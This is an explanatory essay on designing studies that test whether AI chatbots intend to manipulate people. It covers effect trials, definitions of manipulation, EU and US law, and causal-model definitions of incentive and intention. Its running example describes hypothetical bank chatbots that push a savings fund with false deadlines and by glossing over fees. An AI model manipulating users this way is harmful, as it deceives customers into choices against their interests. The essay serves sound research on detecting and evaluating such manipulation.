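# Testing for Intent in Studies of AI Manipulation

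## Why measuring influence does not settle intent

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines AI manipulation roughly as influence by an AI system that changes what a person believes or does, serves some goal, and works without the person's full awareness. Researchers mostly study it through experiments in which people talk with a chatbot or read what it wrote, and the researchers record how far their beliefs or choices move. These effect-based measures show how much people change after contact with a system, whatever caused the system to act as it did. Many formal definitions are intent-based, meaning that they count influence as manipulation only if the system acted in order to cause it.

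Chatbots can have the same influence on people but differ in intent. Suppose a bank offers two chatbots to customers who are deciding where to put their savings. Each customer rates a certain fund from 0 (would never choose it) to 100 (certain to choose it), talks with one of the chatbots for ten minutes, and rates the fund again. Both chatbots raise customers' ratings by 8 points, and both use the same sales pitch. They dwell on the fund's best years, hurry past the fees and warn that the offer closes soon, though it has no closing date. When a customer has already chosen the fund, the first chatbot drops the pitch, confirms the choice and explains the fees. The second gives the same pitch, because it uses an enthusiastic style in every conversation.

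Call them the adjusting chatbot and the enthusiastic chatbot. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a definition of intention that separates the two. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if, once some other action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome, that other action would be just as good for the agent. Their example is a woman who waters her plants to make them grow: if the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. The adjusting chatbot behaves like her. With the customer's choice secured, it has no more use for false urgency. The enthusiastic chatbot goes on watering, so the customer's choice does not seem to have been its reason for talking that way. (One conversation is thin evidence, of course. It may simply have failed to register that the customer had decided.)

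If the bank tried both chatbots only on undecided customers, nobody could use the results to tell the chatbots apart. Both would also mislead the customers equally, which is all that matters for some purposes.

### How an effect study works

The basic tool is the randomised trial. Researchers assign people at random to groups called arms, so that the arms differ on average only in what the researchers do to them. People in the control arm do not get the treatment, so their results show how much people would have moved without it. If customers who talk with a savings chatbot go up by 11 points and those in the control arm go up by 3, the chatbot's effect is 8 points.

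*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), reports nine such studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One task resembles the savings chatbots. Participants divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a stable low-risk fund and a riskier one with higher possible returns. Some then talked with a language model for at least five exchanges, while the control arm turned over cards carrying short written arguments. Afterwards everyone divided the money again. The model argued for one of the funds, and the cards also leaned towards one, so the comparison measures what conversation adds to slanted text, not the model's effect compared with reading nothing.

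There is no neutral way to make that choice. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) call it a puzzle for experimental design because any contact with a system is likely to change people, and some of that change is their own doing or something they want.

Answers on a 0 to 100 scale can be analysed as an average shift, as at the bank, or as a yes-or-no outcome. Akbulut and colleagues used yes-or-no outcomes. For participants who began on the side the model was arguing against, they checked whether the answer crossed the midpoint of 50. For those who began at 50 or already leaned the model's way, they checked whether the answer moved further in that direction. Researchers often compare yes-or-no outcomes with an odds ratio. Suppose 40 of 100 people in the chatbot arm switch to the favoured fund, against 25 of 100 in the control arm. The odds of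 switching are 40 to 60, or 0.67, in the chatbot arm and 25 to 75, or 0.33, in the control arm, so the odds ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot made no difference. In this example 1.6 times as many people switched in the chatbot arm, so an odds ratio of 2 does not mean that twice as many did.

These figures describe efficacy, or how much a system changes people's beliefs or behaviour. The same team also measured propensity, or how often a system uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. They calculated the share of the model's replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. Propensity adds information that efficacy misses, but it would not help the bank distinguish the two savings chatbots, because they use the same tactics equally often with undecided customers.

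Counting cues is in some tension with the team's own concept of manipulation, which they describe as *deliberately* getting round a person's capacity to reason. A count can show that a reply contained a false deadline, but not whether the deadline was there to produce a decision. The team calls its efficacy measure "persuasive" efficacy because the people who changed their minds may have responded to honest arguments as well as to manipulative cues.

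### Prompts, rewards and policies

Describing why a chatbot said what it said requires three ideas from machine learning. The first is the system prompt, a set of instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Akbulut and colleagues used only system prompts to create their two chatbot arms. In both arms, they gave the model a covert goal, such as moving money into the riskier fund. In one arm, they also told the model to use particular manipulative cues. In the other, they did not ask for such cues and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. In either arm, a model that pushed the assigned fund was at least following instructions.

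A language model's behavior depends on its training as well as its prompt. The model first learns to predict large amounts of human writing. Developers then commonly adjust it by reinforcement learning, in which each answer the model produces earns a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. When the score comes from people's ratings, flattering or misleading the raters can raise it, and Bengio and colleagues warn that current methods may reward models for manipulating users. An incentive is a feature of the task or training under which influencing the person would raise the system's score. If the bank had scored its chatbots in training by how much money customers put into the fund, both would have had an incentive to influence customers.

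Incentives are only one way a chatbot can become manipulative. Carroll and colleagues point out that a model can also learn manipulation by imitation, since novels and much of the internet are full of it. The enthusiastic chatbot might have learned its false deadlines from advertising copy, without anyone ever rewarding it for a sale.

Training gives a system a policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do in each situation, including situations no study has tested. Ward and colleagues give the example of a video recommender that scores a point whenever the user watches. The user will watch anything that matches their taste, comedy or drama, and will also watch addictive videos whatever their taste. The recommender can therefore earn the maximum score either by matching the user's taste or by always showing addictive videos, and the viewing figures would be the same under both policies.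 The figures would differ only for a user who is not tempted by addictive videos, who would keep watching under the first policy and stop under the second. Similarly, the savings chatbots' policies coincide for undecided customers and differ for customers who have made up their minds, so a trial on undecided customers covers only the cases where the chatbots behave the same way.

### The missing link

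The gap between the two kinds of question fits in one sentence. An effect study estimates the causal link from the system's message to the change in the person, while a definition of intent also requires a link from the change in the person to the system's objective. As a diagram:

message → change in the person → system's objective

The bank's trial estimates the first arrow at 8 points. More customers would make that estimate more precise, but the trial cannot test the second arrow because it never varies what the chatbot stands to gain from the customer's choice. Mathematical results support the need for both arrows. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove that a system can have an incentive to control something through its decision only if a causal path runs from the decision, through that thing, to the system's score. Ward and colleagues prove that intention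 requires the same path.

The path is necessary for intent but not sufficient. Carroll and colleagues stress that a system may fail to act on an incentive it has because it lacks data, training or capacity. The second arrow therefore raises two questions of fact, whether a change in the customer would raise the chatbot's score and whether the chatbot chose its messages for that reason. The chatbot intends the change only if the change is part of its reason for sending the messages, so that guaranteeing the change in advance would remove that reason. A change in the customer could raise the enthusiastic chatbot's score even if the chatbot did not choose its messages for that reason.

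A trial can also show no effect when the intent is present. A clumsy chatbot might tailor every message to getting customers into the fund and still persuade nobody.

### Who needs the second link

Developers need to know a system's intent to choose a repair. Google DeepMind (2026) measures both efficacy and propensity to build more targeted mitigations, and knowing intent would improve the targeting further. Suppose a developer trains the false deadlines out of both savings chatbots. That would probably fix the enthusiastic one, at least in that respect. The customer's decision would still serve the adjusting one's goal, so one would expect it to find another tactic. For that chatbot, the better repair may be to change the reward. Everitt and colleagues show how to do this with a content recommender. The designers reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's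 preferences, rather than for actual clicks. Shifting the user's opinions then doesn't increase its reward, so it has no incentive to shift them.

Some of a developer's decisions don't depend on whether the model intends to manipulate. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, places harmful manipulation under misuse, where the concern is that a person will use a capable model to manipulate others. The relevant intent is that person's, so efficacy is the right thing to measure. The model's own intent becomes a pressing question when it manipulates people without being asked.

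Whether regulators need a test of intent depends on the law they enforce. The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques in certain circumstances. Article 5(1)(a), quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, covers techniques used "with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting people's behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even where there is no intention to manipulate, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the European Commission's draft guidelines as not requiring human intent to deceive. A European authority could therefore use a well-run trial as evidence of "effect", though it would also have to show, among other things, an impaired ability to decide and a reasonable likelihood of significant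 harm. A test of intent would be relevant to the "objective".

Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation requires intent under US law but not under UK law. An American regulator with a case against a trading algorithm therefore needs some account of intent, and courts have little precedent on what intent means for an algorithm. Carroll and colleagues also insist that the people who build a system remain responsible for its safety whether or not the system intends anything.

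Researchers need to know whether a system intended its influence to understand what they have found. Carroll and colleagues observe that if a study leaves intent out of its definition, it may count as manipulation something a system did once, by accident, while trying actions at random. But a definition that includes intent relies on a property that nobody has an agreed way to measure. Knowing whether there was intent would also help researchers judge how far a result generalizes. A system that works towards an outcome should keep doing so when the topic or the customer changes, whereas a habit of speech should depend on the cues that trigger it.

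### The order of work

A study that sets out to cover both links can proceed as follows.

1. Choose a definition of manipulation and write out its conditions separately, since each will need its own evidence.
2. Draw a causal influence model, a diagram with equations linking the system's decision, its effects in the world and its score.
3. Measure the effect on people in a randomised trial.
4. Measure harm, and covertness, which is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
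5. Run a goal-reversal test: give the system opposite goals in different arms and see whether its influence reverses.
6. Run a payoff-variation test: change what the system stands to gain from influence, without changing what it is told to do.
7. Find out whether the influence is a means, an effect the system needs in order to reach its objective, or a foreseen side effect, which it expects but does not need. A fixed-outcome test guarantees the outcome in advance and checks whether the system stops working towards it, as the bank did by accident when a customer arrived with the choice already made. A blocked-influence test arranges that the message cannot affect the person and checks whether the system still sends it.
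8. Where the means allow, train versions of the model on different rewards and compare what they do.
9. Look for evidence of what the model foresaw when it chose its message.
10. Decide whether the intent belongs to the model, or to whoever wrote its prompt or set its training.
11. Put the parts into a single design with sample sizes, and state which conditions of the definition it leaves untested.

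## Choosing a definition of manipulation and listing its conditions

Most people would call the adjusting chatbot manipulative, because it uses its false deadline to influence customers and drops it once they have chosen. Definitions differ on whether the enthusiastic chatbot, which gives everyone the same pitch, is also manipulative. More customer data cannot resolve that disagreement, so a study has to choose a definition before collecting data.

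### The four axes

Carroll and colleagues sort the existing definitions along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A definition may require any combination of them.

Intent concerns what a system actually does, whereas an incentive is a fact about its task or training and doesn't determine its behaviour. For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They mean this as a description of conduct and make no claim about minds or moral status. Even a lookup table, which pairs each situation with a fixed response, could qualify if its entries matched the choices of a perfect planner. One way to make the idea exact is Ward and colleagues' test of whether guaranteeing an outcome would remove the system's reason to act.

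Many accounts distinguish manipulation from persuasion by its covertness. People can consent to or resist an attempt to change their minds only if they know it is happening and roughly how it works.

Harm is harder to define. The usual approach compares how a person fares with how they would have fared without the influence. For beliefs and preferences, that comparison soon becomes political, because somebody has to decide which changes would have been natural. Manipulation may also leave people better off. For example, making organ donation the default, with a right to opt out, greatly increases registrations, and one could call that a beneficial manipulation. If a cautious researcher ignored harm and counted all intentional influence as manipulation, the definition would include a maths tutor that orders its exercises to change what pupils believe, which any useful tutor tries to do.

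The draft that Carroll and colleagues put out for review proposes that a system manipulates if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human", intentionally and covertly. The final version, of October 2023, keeps the axes but proposes no definition. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, quote the draft's wording as a recent definition of AI manipulation. A study that adopts this definition should cite the draft.

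The draft's hard cases are useful whichever definition a study picks. Its definition includes the phrase "as if" because an incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A half-trained system may have an incentive to manipulate but not yet have learned how. An untrained system with random settings has no score, and therefore no incentive, but by luck it might shift people's beliefs covertly and consistently, and the draft would count it as a manipulator.

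Being that permissive is a problem because any behaviour fits some goal. One can always write an objective that rewards only that behaviour. Carroll and colleagues suggest admitting only goals that describe the behaviour more compactly than a record of the behaviour itself. Under this test, a lookup table that covertly influences everyone it interacts with, in many settings, counts as manipulative. One that influences a single person in a single setting and acts at random elsewhere probably does not, because a goal that picked out the one setting would be as complicated as the behaviour. The enthusiastic chatbot is a borderline case. "Sell the fund" is a short goal that fits everything it does with undecided customers. "Give the pitch" is just as short and better explains why the chatbot continues the pitch after the customer has decided.

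### For and against requiring intent

The best argument for requiring intent is that a chatbot can produce a manipulative message by accident during training. A definition without intent treats a chatbot that sends one false deadline in ten thousand messages, while trying things out, the same as one that sends a false deadline whenever a customer hesitates. Only the second chatbot's behavior gives us reason to expect more false deadlines.

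A study could partly replace an intent condition by requiring that the influence recur across many conversations. This would exclude the accident but not the enthusiastic chatbot, which gives false deadlines in every conversation.

The argument against requiring intent is practical. There is no agreed way to measure intent, so under a definition that requires it, a study's conclusion depends on its weakest measurement. If a test finds no intent, people may also conclude that the system is safe, when the test may have been poor, and customers who believe the deadline lose out either way. Carroll and colleagues make a related point in defence of the cautious policy on harm. They argue that overlooking real interference with people's choices does more damage when the stakes are higher and the system can act more freely.

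### What philosophers require

An influential account in digital ethics requires both intent and concealment. Carroll and colleagues quote its proponents, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, as defining manipulation as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. The argument for requiring concealment is that people can take an influence into account only if they notice it. A customer who knows that the chatbot is pushing the fund can weigh that fact along with the fees and make her own decision. The argument for requiring intent is that people know moods and weather affect their choices unnoticed, and don't feel controlled by them, but they don't expect someone to be interfering on purpose.

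Some manipulation happens in plain view, which is an objection to defining it as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples. One reply is that only the intention behind the influence has to be hidden.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, raises a second objection that matters for experiments. If influence must stay hidden to count as manipulation, then the chatbot has not manipulated a customer who sees through its deadline, and whether the chatbot manipulated depends on how alert the customer was. A laboratory that recruited more alert participants would find less manipulation in the same system. Requiring only an *attempt* to hide the influence would solve this, but Klenk points out that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum explicitly reject that weaker condition.

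The philosopher Marcia Baron sets a weaker condition. On her account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports it, a manipulator needs only to aim at a certain response from someone and be reckless about how to get it. The manipulator need not intend to mislead anybody or be aware of having the aim. Kate Manne, another philosopher, gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who pay her too little attention. The gifts look like an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan has no conscious intention to do so. Small children also seem able to manipulate people before they can form the elaborate intentions that some theories require. A definition that required a conscious plan would therefore exclude many familiar manipulators.

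Klenk defines manipulation by how the manipulator chooses a method. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons they have for doing so. For example, a meditation app's reminders are manipulative if the designers would have sent them even if the reminders did nothing to show users why meditating is worthwhile. This holds whether or not users notice what is going on. The account also covers Adams, a character Klenk borrows from the philosopher Moti Gorin, who openly drinks in front of a recovering alcoholic to beat her to a promotion. It covers a great deal of ordinary salesmanship too, which Klenk accepts because on this view manipulation is not wrong by definition.

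Baron and Klenk both loosen the intent requirement, but they still require that the manipulator aim to influence the person. A study that uses either account must therefore show that the chatbot was trying to influence the customer, though it doesn't need evidence that the chatbot meant to deceive.

### Definitions without intent

Automated design tests give people a reason to define manipulation without requiring intent. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and keeps the one that sells more. The Cardiff University blog post *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) describes software that runs such tests and installs the winner automatically. A designer who only wanted a good website can end up with one that tricks its visitors, even though no person or program planned the trick.

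Philosophers can respond to a case like this by saying that manipulation does not require intent, or that the website does not manipulate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia says many readers will probably dislike both answers and lists some compromises. One is to say that technology manipulates in a looser sense than people do. Another is to blame a designer who did not take enough care to prevent the result.

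Kenton and colleagues (2021), who write about language agents, avoid the issue of intent. Carroll and colleagues report that the Kenton definition requires the person's response to benefit the system in some way, and that it considers whether the influence bypassed the person's rational deliberation. Experimenters can apply this definition without a theory of what goes on inside the model, because the scoring rule shows whether the system benefits and the conversation gives evidence about the person's deliberation. However, the benefit can be a coincidence. If the bank scores its chatbots by sales, the enthusiastic one benefits from every sale, whatever the reason for its pitch.

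Biologists have long had to describe animals that deceive without planning to, such as a harmless snake that misleads predators because it has a venomous snake's colours. *Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) proposes that a state is deceptive because it has the function of causing misinformation. *We should move on from signalling-based analyses of biological deception* (Krstić, 2023) requires both that the state has the function of misleading and that it does mislead. In one common biological sense, the function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection preserved it. This idea carries over to AI because training also selects. A chatbot's false deadline would be deceptive if training had preserved it *because* it misled customers.

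A study using this definition would look for evidence in the model's training history. The enthusiastic chatbot's deadlines have the function of misleading customers if rewards for sales reinforced them, but probably not if the chatbot merely copied them from advertising. These accounts define deception, however, and Krstić observes that manipulation still has no satisfactory definition. A researcher who borrows the functional account would have to add a condition about influence on what the person believes or does.

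Some definitions of manipulation do not require a manipulator. The chapter *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour that an injustice explains, in the relevant sense. Technology can make injustice possible, so on this view it can manipulate people without having agency or intentions.

El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) look at the process of influence. Akbulut and colleagues, who build on that work, treat manipulation as persuasion that subverts a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers evidence and leaves the person free to scrutinise it. Manipulation always does "process harm" and may also do "outcome harm", such as a bad investment. A customer who is given a false deadline for moving her money therefore suffers process harm even if she leaves it where it was. The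 approach also suits developers, because they can observe what a model says before they release it. But the definition still contains the word "deliberately", so anyone who applies it strictly has to consider intent.

### How the law chooses

The ban in the EU's AI Act lets an authority rely on a technique's effect alone, but it also uses the phrase "purposefully manipulative", which is harder to interpret. Franklin and colleagues, working from the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023, interpreted the phrase in terms of incentives, intent and covertness. They count a technique as purposefully manipulative when the system gains reward by aiming for an outcome through an action that people have little awareness of. DLA Piper reads the European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines as requiring no human intent to deceive, which is easier for regulators to apply.

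The Act relies more on harm than on intent. Akbulut and colleagues describe Article 5 as a definition by outcome, because the ban depends on actual or likely significant harm. They set a lower threshold in their own experiments, partly because inflicting significant harm on participants would be unethical. Franklin and colleagues object that the Act protects behaviour but overlooks preferences. A system could change people's preferences now and their behaviour much later, and a regulator who watched only behaviour would miss the connection.

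According to Carroll and colleagues, most American state and federal law on deceptive trade practices does not require proof of intent, because intent is so hard to prove, although courts still treat such proof as important evidence. Courts commonly ask how a reasonable person would have understood an advertisement, but that test fits badly when a company writes each message for one individual at one moment. The company may not be able to recover every version it sent.

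Financial regulators generally describe market manipulation as behaviour that gives a false impression of real supply and demand. Only American law also requires intent, so a trading algorithm could behave identically in London and New York and count as a manipulator only in London. Carroll and colleagues note that the intent requirement is hardest to remove in criminal law.

The table below applies the main definitions to the enthusiastic chatbot, on the assumption that it has no aim concerning the customer.

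| Definition | Must the system aim to change the person? | Does the enthusiastic chatbot manipulate? |
|---|---|---|
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Yes, and covertly | No |
| Baron | Yes, with recklessness about the means | No |
| Klenk | Yes, without care for the person's reasons | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | Yes, if sales raise its score and the pitch bypasses deliberation |
| Functional accounts | No | Yes, if training kept the deadlines because they misled people |
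| El-Sayed and colleagues | Yes, if "deliberately" is strict | Only on a loose reading |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Disputed | Possibly, if it impairs decisions and significant harm is likely |

### Turning a definition into questions

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation can be defined. Felicia Ackerman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, argues that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for it. A study can accept this and still proceed by following Anne Barnhill's advice, given in the same entry, to isolate the feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and ask whether that sort of influence is a problem.

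A long list of features, of which a system must show "some or all", makes a poor definition of manipulation. According to Cardiff University's post, such lists give designers conflicting instructions. For example, being open with people may get in the way of preventing harm. The lists also leave it unclear what two cases of manipulation have in common. The problem is worse for experimenters, because they can choose the features after seeing the results.

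A safer procedure is to name the required conditions in advance and report the result for each separately. Readers who prefer another definition can then reach their own verdict. For a study of the model's intent, reasonable core conditions are that the model influenced the person, acted in order to have that influence, and did so without the person's full awareness. The study can leave harm out of the definition and report it as its own result.

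The following questions cover the conditions in the definitions above. Few studies will need them all.

1. **Manipulator.** Whose influence is the study judging: the model's, the operator's or the developer's?
2. **Target.** What should change: a belief, a preference, a feeling or an action? By when?
3. **Success.** Did it change more than it would have without the system? Does the definition require success, or only an attempt?
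4. **Incentive.** Would that change raise the system's score, in its task or in its training?
5. **Aim.** Did the system act in order to cause the change? Would guaranteeing the change in advance have removed its reason to act?
6. **Pattern.** Does the influence recur across people and topics, as a simple goal would predict, or did it happen once?
7. **Function.** Did training preserve the tactic because of its effect on people?
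8. **Foresight.** Did the system expect its message to have that effect?
9. **Care.** Would the system have used the same tactic even if it showed the person no reason to act?
10. **Reasoning.** Did the tactic get round the person's reasoning, for instance through a false claim or a known bias?
11. **Covertness.** Was the person unaware of the attempt, of how it worked, or of its effect on their decision?
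12. **Harm.** Was the person worse off than they would otherwise have been? Does a subverted decision count as harm in itself, or only its consequences?

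## Writing incentive and intention as a causal model

Two of the questions on that list are about causes: whether a change in the person would raise the system's score, and whether the system acted to bring about that change. A chatbot's message usually affects a person in several ways at once, and it is easy to lose track of which effects matter to the score. In a causal influence model, the researcher writes down each effect and what follows from it, and can then calculate incentive and intention.

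### Decisions, chance and score

Ward and colleagues describe a video recommender simple enough to work through by hand. It picks one video for a user and earns a point if the user watches. It has a record from earlier visits of whether the user prefers comedy or drama.

The model has three kinds of variable. The decision variable is what the system chooses, in this case the video. The utility variable is the score. Chance variables are whatever else the researcher wants to track, such as the user's taste and whether the user watches. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into the decision means that the system can see that variable when it chooses. The recommender's arrows are:

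- taste → video
- taste → watching
- video → watching
- watching → score

Every variable except the decision also has an equation:

- Taste is comedy or drama, with probability 0.5 each.
- Watching is "yes" if the video matches the taste or is addictive, and "no" otherwise.
- The score is 1 if watching is "yes" and 0 if it is "no".

The video has no equation because the recommender's policy determines it. Given a policy, one can calculate the expected score, which is the average over all possible outcomes of chance. Ward and colleagues call each complete outcome a setting. This model has two settings, one in which the user prefers comedy and one in which the user prefers drama. A policy of always showing comedy scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so its expected score is 0.5.

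Researchers can also ask what would happen if something outside the system fixed one of the variables. Such an intervention replaces the variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. If an intervention sets watching to "yes", every policy scores 1. Observing that a user watched gives some evidence that the video was suitable or addictive, whereas forcing the user to watch would give no evidence about the video.

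A savings chatbot fits the same pattern. The decision is what the chatbot says. The chance variables might include the customer's initial preference, whether the customer believes the offer is about to close, and the fund the customer picks. The score is whatever the bank rewards. Most results in this literature cover a single decision, so a ten-minute conversation has to be modeled as one choice, made at the start, of a policy for replying to whatever the customer says.

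### Incentive as a path through the person

Everitt and colleagues call their formal version of an incentive an *instrumental control incentive*. To check for one, take an optimal policy, meaning one with the highest possible expected score, and keep the system's choice as it is. Then swap the person's response for the response that some other choice would have produced. If the expected score changes, the person's response matters to the score. In symbols, let U be the score, X the person's response, and X_d the response that choice *d* would have produced. The condition is

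E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

for some choice *d*, given what the system can see. It must hold under every optimal policy.

The recommender can score its point with a user who likes drama by showing either a drama or an addictive video. If we keep either video but change the user's response to not watching, as it would have been for a comedy, the score drops from 1 to 0. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on whether the user watches.

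The definition excludes anything the system cannot influence. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a system that recommends posts would benefit if it could choose users' initial opinions, but no post can change those. It can have an incentive to control users' opinions after they see the posts, for instance because more emotional users may click more predictably. The definition also excludes effects that don't influence the score, even if every optimal policy produces them.

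A causal path from the decision through the person to the score shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that for any diagram with such a path, some set of equations creates the incentive, but the true equations may differ. A missing path rules out the incentive, so the diagram is most useful for showing that a design lacks one. It cannot compare the strength of incentives, and it is hard to apply when the causal relationships change over time, as they may when a customer grows suspicious halfway through a conversation.

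A system may not act on an incentive because the definition concerns optimal policies, which training rarely produces. Carroll and colleagues give this as one reason an incentive may not be pursued. Training can only reinforce behaviour that the system has tried, so a recommender that never showed an addictive video during training could not learn that such videos score well. Training might also settle on a policy that no small adjustment improves, although a very different policy would do better.

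They add that incentives depend on how much power the system has over people and on the period over which training rewards it. A recommender cannot make someone addicted with a single video, but one that training rewards for total viewing over a year has many chances to cause addiction. A model of a single recommendation would miss that incentive, so the researcher's model should cover the same period as the reward.

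### What the law and the philosophers of cause require of intention

Intention depends on why the system follows the policy it has, whether or not that policy is the best one. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law, on the ground that courts will probably have to judge algorithms by existing precedent. The paper lists twelve requirements for a definition of intent, and several bear directly on experiments:

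- The agent must have had another action available.
- It must have foreseen that its action could cause the result, by its own lights and not those of a reasonable observer.
- The result need not have been likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that a hit is improbable still intends to hit.
- Intent depends on how things stood when the agent acted, whether or not the attempt succeeded.
- If the agent intends an end, it also intends the steps that are necessary to reach it. An English court held that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official.

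The second requirement explains a case that philosophers have discussed for decades. Louis is driving to kill his uncle, and he is so agitated that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian.

Ashton's own definition of direct intent requires that the agent had alternatives, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that the action could cause it, and aimed at it. The last condition is the problem, because Ashton allows an *implicit* aim, which exists whenever the agent had another action that it foresaw as less likely to cause the result. This is meant to reflect how courts reason. A court doesn't need a confession to conclude that someone who fired a loaded gun at another person's head meant harm.

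For a chatbot, though, the condition for implicit aim is far too easy to satisfy. Suppose a recommender shows addictive videos and can predict that they will worsen the user's mood, but the mood doesn't affect its score. A comedy would have been less likely to worsen the user's mood, so under this condition the recommender implicitly aimed to worsen it. A chatbot could make almost any effect of its message less likely by saying nothing, so nearly everything it foresaw would count as intended. Ashton accepts that the condition needs care, and a study of manipulation needs a narrower one.

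The law has a separate category, oblique intent, for side effects that the agent knew were almost certain, such as the deaths of passengers when someone bombs a plane to collect the insurance. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds it to the causal definitions. The definitions below cover only direct intent.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines a narrower kind of aim by giving the agent a score for each way things could turn out. Roughly, someone who takes an action intends an outcome if they would not have taken the action had it made no difference to that outcome.

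That rough version fails when the agent has more than one reason. In their example, a different Louis plants a bomb where two people, Rufus and Sibella, are having lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so the rough version implies that he intended neither death. Ignoring the risk of prison, planting the bomb is worth 100 to him and staying at home is worth 0. If Rufus's death is guaranteed, staying at home is worth 50, which is still less than 100. If both deaths are guaranteed, staying at home is also worth 100, and Louis no longer has a reason to plant the bomb.

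Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a set of outcomes that, once guaranteed, makes some alternative at least as good as what the agent did. The agent intends to affect every outcome in that set. The set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it has this effect. Otherwise, one could add any bystander's death to the set, and the definition would imply that Louis intended that death too.

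### The expected-utility definition, step by step

Ward and colleagues build on this definition. In their plain version, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action just as good as the one it chose. They then refine this version in two ways.

An agent may have several reasons for an action. In one example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax bill, and she wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. Giving also signs her up for a newsletter. As with the two victims of the bomb, the definition looks for a minimal set of outcomes, which here includes helping, looking good and saving tax but not the newsletter.

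The other refinement deals with chance. A spy sends an enemy submarine false directions to lure it into a minefield. Sometimes the signal doesn't arrive, and the submarine picks a direction at random and hits the mines anyway. The spy wanted this but didn't intentionally cause it, because the submarine would have hit the mines whatever the spy sent. So the definition must also identify a minimal set of *settings* in which the outcome is guaranteed.

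The formal definition puts these together. Let π be the policy the system follows and π′ an alternative from a list of policies it could have followed, which Ward and colleagues call the reference set. Let Y be a set of variables and W the settings in which to fix them. (W can be different for each variable.) The system intentionally causes an outcome in a particular setting if:

1. the outcome's variable is in Y, and the setting is one of those in which W fixes it;
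2. for some π′ in the reference set,

   E[score under π] ≤ E[score under π′, with Y held in W at the values it takes under π];

3. no smaller choice of Y or W would satisfy the inequality.

The left-hand side is the score the system expects from π. The right-hand side is the score it would expect from π′ if it still got the same outcomes in Y. If the right-hand side is at least as large, then obtaining those outcomes was the reason for choosing π over π′. Both sides use the system's own beliefs about the world, so an effect it did not foresee cannot count as intended.

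Ward and colleagues identify the particular outcome that an agent intended differently from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whose earlier definition picks the best outcome that the agent considers possible. Suppose that a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, and that this gives the recommender its highest score. Under the earlier definition, the recommender would intend the user to "watch" while asleep, which it cannot influence, and would not intend an awake user to watch. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it would intend an awake user to watch, but not a sleeping one. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts this newer definition, though it applies the test to the reasons behind an algorithm's design.

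### Working out the recommender's intentions

Suppose the recommender always shows addictive videos. Everyone watches, so the expected score is 1. Take always showing comedy as the alternative. It scores 1 with comedy fans and 0 with drama fans:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

This is less than 1, so something must explain why the recommender did not just show comedy. If the user were guaranteed to watch, always showing comedy would score 1 with everyone, the same as showing addictive videos. The inequality therefore holds, and the recommender intended the user to watch.

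Minimality narrows the verdict to specific groups of users. If the recommender always showed comedy, comedy fans would still watch, so it is enough to guarantee that drama fans watch. Compared with that policy, the recommender intentionally caused only drama fans to watch. By the same reasoning, it intentionally caused only comedy fans to watch when compared with always showing drama.

We next add the user's mood to the model, with an arrow from video to mood because addictive videos make it worse. There is no arrow from mood to score. To check whether the recommender intended the bad mood, we guarantee it while the recommender shows comedy. The expected score is still 0.5, because only comedy fans watch. Guaranteeing both the bad mood and watching raises the score to 1, but guaranteeing watching alone does too, so the pair isn't minimal. The recommender therefore did not intend the bad mood,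 even if its choice of video reliably caused it.

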